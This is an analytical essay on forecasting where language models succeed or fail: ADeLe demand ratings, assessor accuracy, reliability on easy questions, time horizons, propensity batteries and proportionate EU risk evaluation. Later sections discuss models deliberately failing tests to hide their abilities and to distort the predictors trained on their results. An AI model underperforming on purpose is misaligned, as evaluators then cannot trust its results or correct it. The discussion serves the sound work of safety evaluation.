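These assessors were baselines, so their results don't show the best possible performance. PredictaBoard also lets assessors use a model's internal activity while it processes the question, which none of the baselines did.

### ADeLe's prediction results

In the study that Schellaert didn't work on, Zhou and colleagues did much better with ADeLe's ratings. For each of their 15 models, they trained a random forest that used only the 18 demand levels of each question and a measure of how hard its answer was to guess. They compared these forests with a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta that read the full text of the question, and with random forests that used standard numerical representations of the words.

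On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor and the fine-tuned LLaMA separated successes from failures about equally well, each with an average AUROC of about 0.84 (weighted toward the more accurate models). The demand-based assessor's predicted probabilities were more reliable, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.04 for LLaMA.

The researchers then held back whole tasks from the training data. AUROC fell to 0.81 for the demand-based assessor, 0.79 for LLaMA and 0.74 for the word-based forest. When they held back whole benchmarks, the demand-based assessor's AUROC fell to 0.75, and the other two assessors' scores fell much more. The demand-based assessor's calibration error rose to 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks, which is still low.

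The 0.84 is not directly comparable with PredictaBoard's 0.7, because ADeLe's battery is much more varied. GPT-4o's accuracy ranges from 27% on its chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic, so an assessor can predict success fairly well by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. Suppose a system solves 90% of one benchmark and 30% of another of the same size. A predictor using only the benchmark each question belonged to would have an AUROC of 0.81.

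ADeLe's result is still meaningful, and its 0.75 is the more impressive number, because recognising a benchmark doesn't help an assessor that has never seen results from it. But some of that score could come from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. A company whose tickets are all of roughly the same kind needs an assessor that can tell hard instances from easy ones within a single benchmark, and the overall AUROC doesn't measure how well ADeLe does that.

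### Readable demands or raw text

The main attraction of ADeLe's assessor is that people can understand its inputs. If it predicts failure on a medical question, an engineer can see that the question requires level 5 applied-science knowledge and perhaps give the model a reference book. A fine-tuned LLaMA returns only a low probability. Readable inputs also seem to transfer better to new benchmarks, probably because a demand for logical reasoning means much the same thing in each benchmark, while the wording that signalled a hard question in an old benchmark may not appear in a new one.

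The forest isn't so easy to interpret, since it combines 19 numbers through many decision trees. It learns directly from the demands and the results, without using the model's 18 ability scores. So its success is good evidence that the demand ratings contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the ability scores pass Burden's test of validity.

Zhou and colleagues give some examples of predictions from ability scores. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It solved 90.5% of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics where a typical question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. It solved 13.3% of the hard version of OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. The scores correctly predict that the model does better on GSM8K. But an ability of 4.5 means a success rate of about half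 at level 4.5, so a reader who compared one scale at a time and forgot that high demands add up would probably have expected more than 13.3% on OlymMATH.

Training and testing the demand-based forest took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the LLaMA assessor needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor. But the forest's figure excludes the ratings, and a language model has to rate each new question on all 18 rubrics before the forest can make a prediction. For a short support ticket, that could easily cost more than letting the chatbot answer, which would defeat one purpose of predicting in advance. A cheaper annotator would help. Ratings from the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 predicted about as well as GPT-4o's, while those from LLaMA-3.1-8B did moderately worse.

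An assessor that uses the raw text is a sensible choice if the new questions will resemble the old ones and nobody needs an explanation. Its calibration is worse, but an operator can often correct that with some extra test results. ADeLe's ratings are worth the extra work when the questions will change or when someone has to address the failures.

### Why predictions transfer poorly

Every assessor discussed here did worse on unfamiliar material, and researchers disagree about why. *General Scales* attributes the drop to its data. Its 63 tasks leave out many combinations of demands, and few of its questions are hard enough to make the strongest models fail. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better coverage could make predictions on new tasks as good as those on familiar ones.

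*100 instances is all you need* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It tests a general assessor, trained on results from many language models, that predicts a new model's success from its answers to a small set of reference questions. On familiar kinds of questions, the general assessor worked about as well as one trained on the new model's full results, and choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as some more elaborate methods. On unfamiliar questions, the predictions were worse and no method was clearly best, which the paper interprets as a sign that "the inherent predictability of LLMs is low".

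ADeLe's results count against a strong version of this view. With the same models and the same held-out tasks, changing the assessor's inputs from words to demands raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81, so at least some of the apparent unpredictability came from the assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out more generally that seemingly random errors may show a pattern once someone finds the right features.

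There is still a limit to how well an assessor can predict success. If a model had a 70% chance of success on every question, no assessor could do better than an AUROC of 0.5, however much data it had. Evaluators could estimate this limit by asking a model the same questions many times, with small changes in wording, and seeing how often the result changes. They could also add more varied benchmarks to the assessor's training data and check whether its predictions on new ones improve. If the predictions stopped improving well short of the limit, the assessor's features would probably be the cause.

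The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are easier or harder to predict. *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction* (2024) tried to predict a model's score on a whole task from the task's instructions. The predictions were typically off by 20 points or more on a 100-point scale, and better-performing models were less predictable. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4o was the most predictable of their 15 models and that small models were less predictable. These findings don't flatly contradict each other, because the first study looked at scores on whole tasks and the second at the ranking of single questions. But they give little basis for guessing how predictable the models of late 2026 are.

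Today's models would fail on even fewer of ADeLe's questions than the original 15 did, so an assessor would have few failures to learn from unless the battery gets harder. These tests also don't cover agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Pacchiardi and colleagues say their framework could be applied to agents, but they also cite a report that a software-engineering agent's failures could not be reliably anticipated. An agent's success can depend on a broken web page or a misleading file it finds halfway through a task, and an assessor given only the initial request has no information about either.

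## What the method can contribute to a safety assessment

Safety assessors have to make decisions with predictors that still miss many failures. Under the strict default in Schellaert's Future of Life Institute profile, anyone who isn't confident that a system will avoid catastrophic failure should assume that it will fail that way. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system.

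*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Schellaert co-wrote, develops a similar idea into a research programme and argues that predictability should come before performance. Because nobody can verify that a general-purpose system works for every input, the paper proposes the more modest goal of finding the conditions under which it predictably works, called the *validity envelope*, and keeping the system within them. To define this envelope, an evaluator chooses a minimum success rate and a maximum prediction error, then looks for the largest set of situations that meets both. "Success" can mean a safe or fair result as well as a correct one.

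The paper's example is the group's 2022 experiment on reformatting data with GPT-3. Refusing every instance to which the assessor assigned less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate rose from 55.2% on all instances to 69.2% on those that remained, so about three in ten of the accepted answers were still wrong. A higher threshold would remove more of these wrong answers, but also more of the correct ones.

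An operator can also check the output after the system has run, as content filters do. Judging safety is easier when the output is available, but the check comes too late if the system has already acted.

### Errors on easy questions

The simplest envelope would be "questions that people find easy". If a system never failed on those, users could keep to them and would not need an assessor. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a safe region in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), a separate study from ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou also led. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the open BLOOM project. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions or please human raters.

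The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and transformed information, for example by rescheduling an agenda. The researchers asked each question in 15 natural phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They estimated each question's difficulty from features such as the number of carries in a sum, and used a survey to convert the estimates into the percentage of people expected to fail. They classed answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers were refusals, evasions and text that didn't answer the question.

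Larger models and models with further training gave more correct answers. Accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, so people's sense of difficulty is a useful predictor of accuracy. But the models still made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

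Avoidance fell sharply and almost disappeared in GPT-4, and wrong answers took much of its place. Suppose an older model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The newer model is twice as accurate, but it gives wrong answers to 88% of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 29% for the older model.

Much of the older models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it wasn't prudence. The further-trained models more often said that they didn't know, which is better, but not often enough to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. Still, gibberish can't mislead a user. In a second survey, people checking the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers as correct. The models and the people checking them were both reliable only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams.

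These results are now dated, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length, as the leading ones do today. Newer tests suggest that the best models have become more consistent but are still not fully reliable. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with reliability across varied prompts. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 scored 96% for ordinary accuracy and 88% for reliability, while Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 83.1% and 40%.

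Repeating a test can also change the result. *Beyond accuracy* reports results for twelve models, each run three times on automated medical assessment. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run, so a single run could have placed them among the best.

In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models scored close to full marks, and their errors were concentrated in probabilistic reasoning and fast-changing knowledge. This is the sort of predictable pattern advocated in the 2024 study. However, models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model to check the first would not have caught those errors. These results don't show whether models have stopped making errors on easy questions, because the newer studies measured different things.

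### Different users, different results

The safe region also depends on who is using the system. Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023), in *Your Prompt is My Command*, call a system's usefulness across one person's tasks its "human-centred generality". For a user h and a model M, they define it as

V = Σ P(t | h) × P(p | t, h, M) × v(M, t, p)

The first term is how likely the user is to need task t, the second is how likely they are to phrase it as prompt p, and v is the value of the result to them. The sum runs over all tasks and prompts. The value accounts for the effort of writing the prompt and checking the answer, and for the harm if the answer is wrong, which is small for a sale price but could be fatal for a drug dose.

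Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time with one phrasing and 60% with another. Someone who uses the better phrasing nine times out of ten will see the model succeed about 92% of the time, while someone who uses it twice out of ten will see 67%. A benchmark that uses only the better phrasing would overstate the second person's success rate by 28 percentage points.

Filling in the formula is hard because evaluators rarely know what people ask or how. The 2024 study used natural prompts but had no data on how often people use each one. The average is also the wrong measure for deliberate misuse, because an attacker keeps trying prompts until one works, regardless of how often people normally use them.

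### How near a dangerous level of ability is

An assessor worried about misuse or loss of control needs to know whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon, which is the best-known measure of progress. METR rates tasks, mainly in software, by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours.

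The ADeLe Team sees METR's measure of human task time as very close to ADeLe's own scale for volume, except that METR measured the times and ADeLe uses a rubric. The team accepts that human time predicts success well but argues that any single dimension explains and predicts less than many dimensions do. For example, checking a long ledger and finding a new proof might both take a person a day, but a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

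The team is judging a rival to its own method, and the time horizon has advantages. Hours are easy to understand, and a single trend is easy to follow and extrapolate. Tasks can also keep getting longer, whereas ADeLe's questions stop at level 5. Timing people on very long tasks is expensive, however. One trend may be enough for deciding when to begin more costly tests.

An assessor also has to combine the 18 ability scores before making a yes-or-no decision. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggested using ADeLe in four cognitive domains to help decide which models count as "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act. They compared several ways of averaging the domains but didn't prescribe one or set a threshold. The choice of average can change the decision.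 A model with abilities of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5, so it would pass a threshold of 3 only if the arithmetic mean were used.

A profile becomes more useful once the assessor has a particular threat in mind. A model might have the knowledge an attack requires but lack the reasoning, and a single score would not show this. Some attacks are too dangerous to test, so Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, suggest testing models on harmless tasks that share the relevant features and extrapolating, as engineers estimate a material's strength without destroying the structure. Demand ratings suit this approach because an evaluator can rate a dangerous task without asking a model to do it. But the accuracy of the extrapolation depends on how closely the harmless tasks match the dangerous one, and ADeLe's predictions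 were already worse on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) instead want safety tests to study users and focus on "uplift", how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Voudouris and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the people in the trial, including their skills, motivation and knowledge of how to get around safeguards. This is a good reason to be careful about generalising from one trial, but an assessor who wants to know what an amateur could do with a model has to study amateurs at some point.

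### Ability and propensity

A system's ability to cause harm does not determine how readily it will do so. Voudouris and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo but not Schellaert, treat both capabilities and propensities as *dispositions*, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. To measure fragility, one varies the force and records when glasses break.

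An evaluator measures a capability by varying the demands of the task, and a propensity, meaning what a system tends to do, by varying the incentives. To measure honesty under pressure, for instance, one could vary how urgent a request seems, how well the user justifies it and whether anyone appears to be watching, then record how often the system gives advice it shouldn't. This produces a curve showing how the system's behaviour changes with pressure.

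Voudouris and colleagues contrast such curves with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They think red-teaming yields anecdotes, because it can't distinguish what a system does only under contrived provocation from what it would do routinely. But one successful attack proves that the behaviour is possible, and if the harm is serious enough, that may justify delaying release. The curves are more useful for estimating how often the behaviour will occur.

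Members of the Valencia group and outside collaborators, including the independent researcher Pablo Moreno Casares, have started to extend demand scales to propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that more of a tendency isn't always better. Suppose a model can choose a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, so only a model with a moderate attitude to risk takes the second, which is the best choice.

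Each item therefore has an ideal band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the chance of success is

P = A / [(1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))]

Here θ is the system's propensity, a sets how sharply the chance of success falls at the limits, and A makes that chance 100% in the middle of the band. The gambling item's band runs from −3 to 1, where higher numbers mean more risk aversion. If a is 1.65, a system with a propensity of −1 is certain to choose well, one at 1 does so slightly more than half the time, and one at 3 does so only 4% of the time. With no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary IRT model for abilities.

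The researchers built tests for four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, preferring red to blue, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They used prompts to push models from six families towards either extreme, and could measure how far each model had shifted. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and adding them to capabilities improved the predictions. But the prompts had created many of these tendencies, and such tendencies are easier to detect than unprompted ones.

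In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 28 propensities, including conscientiousness, need for power and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice items, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then assigned each item a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of items and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%.

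The second figure is less impressive than it looks because there are only six intended bands, three for each direction of bias. A rater that recognised only the direction and always gave the middle band would match a third of the items exactly and come within one level on all of them. So the check doesn't show that GPT-5.1 can tell neighbouring levels apart. It also doesn't estimate any system's propensity, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge. The battery provides materials for future studies, and no assessor could yet use it to clear a model for release.

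### Rare failures, hidden abilities and agents

Catastrophic failures should be rare, which makes them hard to predict from test results. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests, all representative of real use.

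An ability score describes the difficulty level at which a system succeeds half the time, so it doesn't solve this problem. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, success reaches 99.9% only about seven levels below the system's ability. A model with an ability of 6 would not be that reliable even at level 0. Real curves may be steeper, but the errors on easy questions in the 2024 study are a reason to measure success on easy questions directly instead of relying on the formula.

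A system might also not do its best when tested. Voudouris and colleagues list signs of oversight among the incentives that may change behaviour, and a test usually contains many such signs. ADeLe would record deliberate failures as low ability, which is dangerous because the system could do more than its results suggest. An assessor that never sees a system's answers is still trained on the system's past results, so the system could distort the assessor's predictions by deliberately failing the tests that supply the training data. Evaluators can vary the signs of oversight and see whether results change, but they can't be sure they have removed them all.

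Evaluating an agent also raises the question of what exactly was tested. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a model becomes a different system, with different dispositions, when it is given safety filters or tools. A fragile glass is still fragile in a padded box, and an assessor may likewise need to know about both the model and its safeguards. Giving an agent access to a company's email or payment system changes the harm it can do without changing its scores on text questions. The ADeLe Team thinks its method can extend to other kinds of AI system, and has asked other researchers to help build versions for newer models and agents.

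### How much testing is enough

An assessor with enough money could reduce some of this uncertainty by testing for longer. The AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks since August 2025, but EU law also requires regulators to act proportionately. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) considers how to reconcile these requirements. Half of its 22 authors, including Schellaert, worked at the EU AI Office or the Joint Research Centre, and Hernández-Orallo was among the others.

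EU law has three conditions for a proportionate measure, and the paper applies each to evaluations:

- An evaluation is *suitable* if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- It is *necessary* if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusion into the provider's business.
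- It is *balanced* if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information gained. This depends on how risky the model appears and on the size of the provider.

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the faulty code, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but harder to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, is more realistic, and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless there were signs of higher risk.

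The paper doesn't endorse capability-oriented evaluation or mention ADeLe, demand scales or IRT. It leaves open how to measure the information an evaluation provides, and says that the final balance requires a value judgement. Demand ratings could help with part of that measurement by showing whether a test has enough instances near the level where a model begins to fail. A test with too few of these instances is unlikely to be sensitive, however much it costs.

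The weakness of starting with simple tasks is the assumption that a model that fails them would also fail real ones. Mougan and colleagues limit this assumption to models that fail "convincingly and unambiguously", which is sensible, because the models in the 2024 study failed some easy questions while solving much harder ones. But a model that was hiding its abilities could also fail convincingly, which would end the testing at the first stage. Before accepting such a failure, an assessor should check whether the model has solved similar problems elsewhere.
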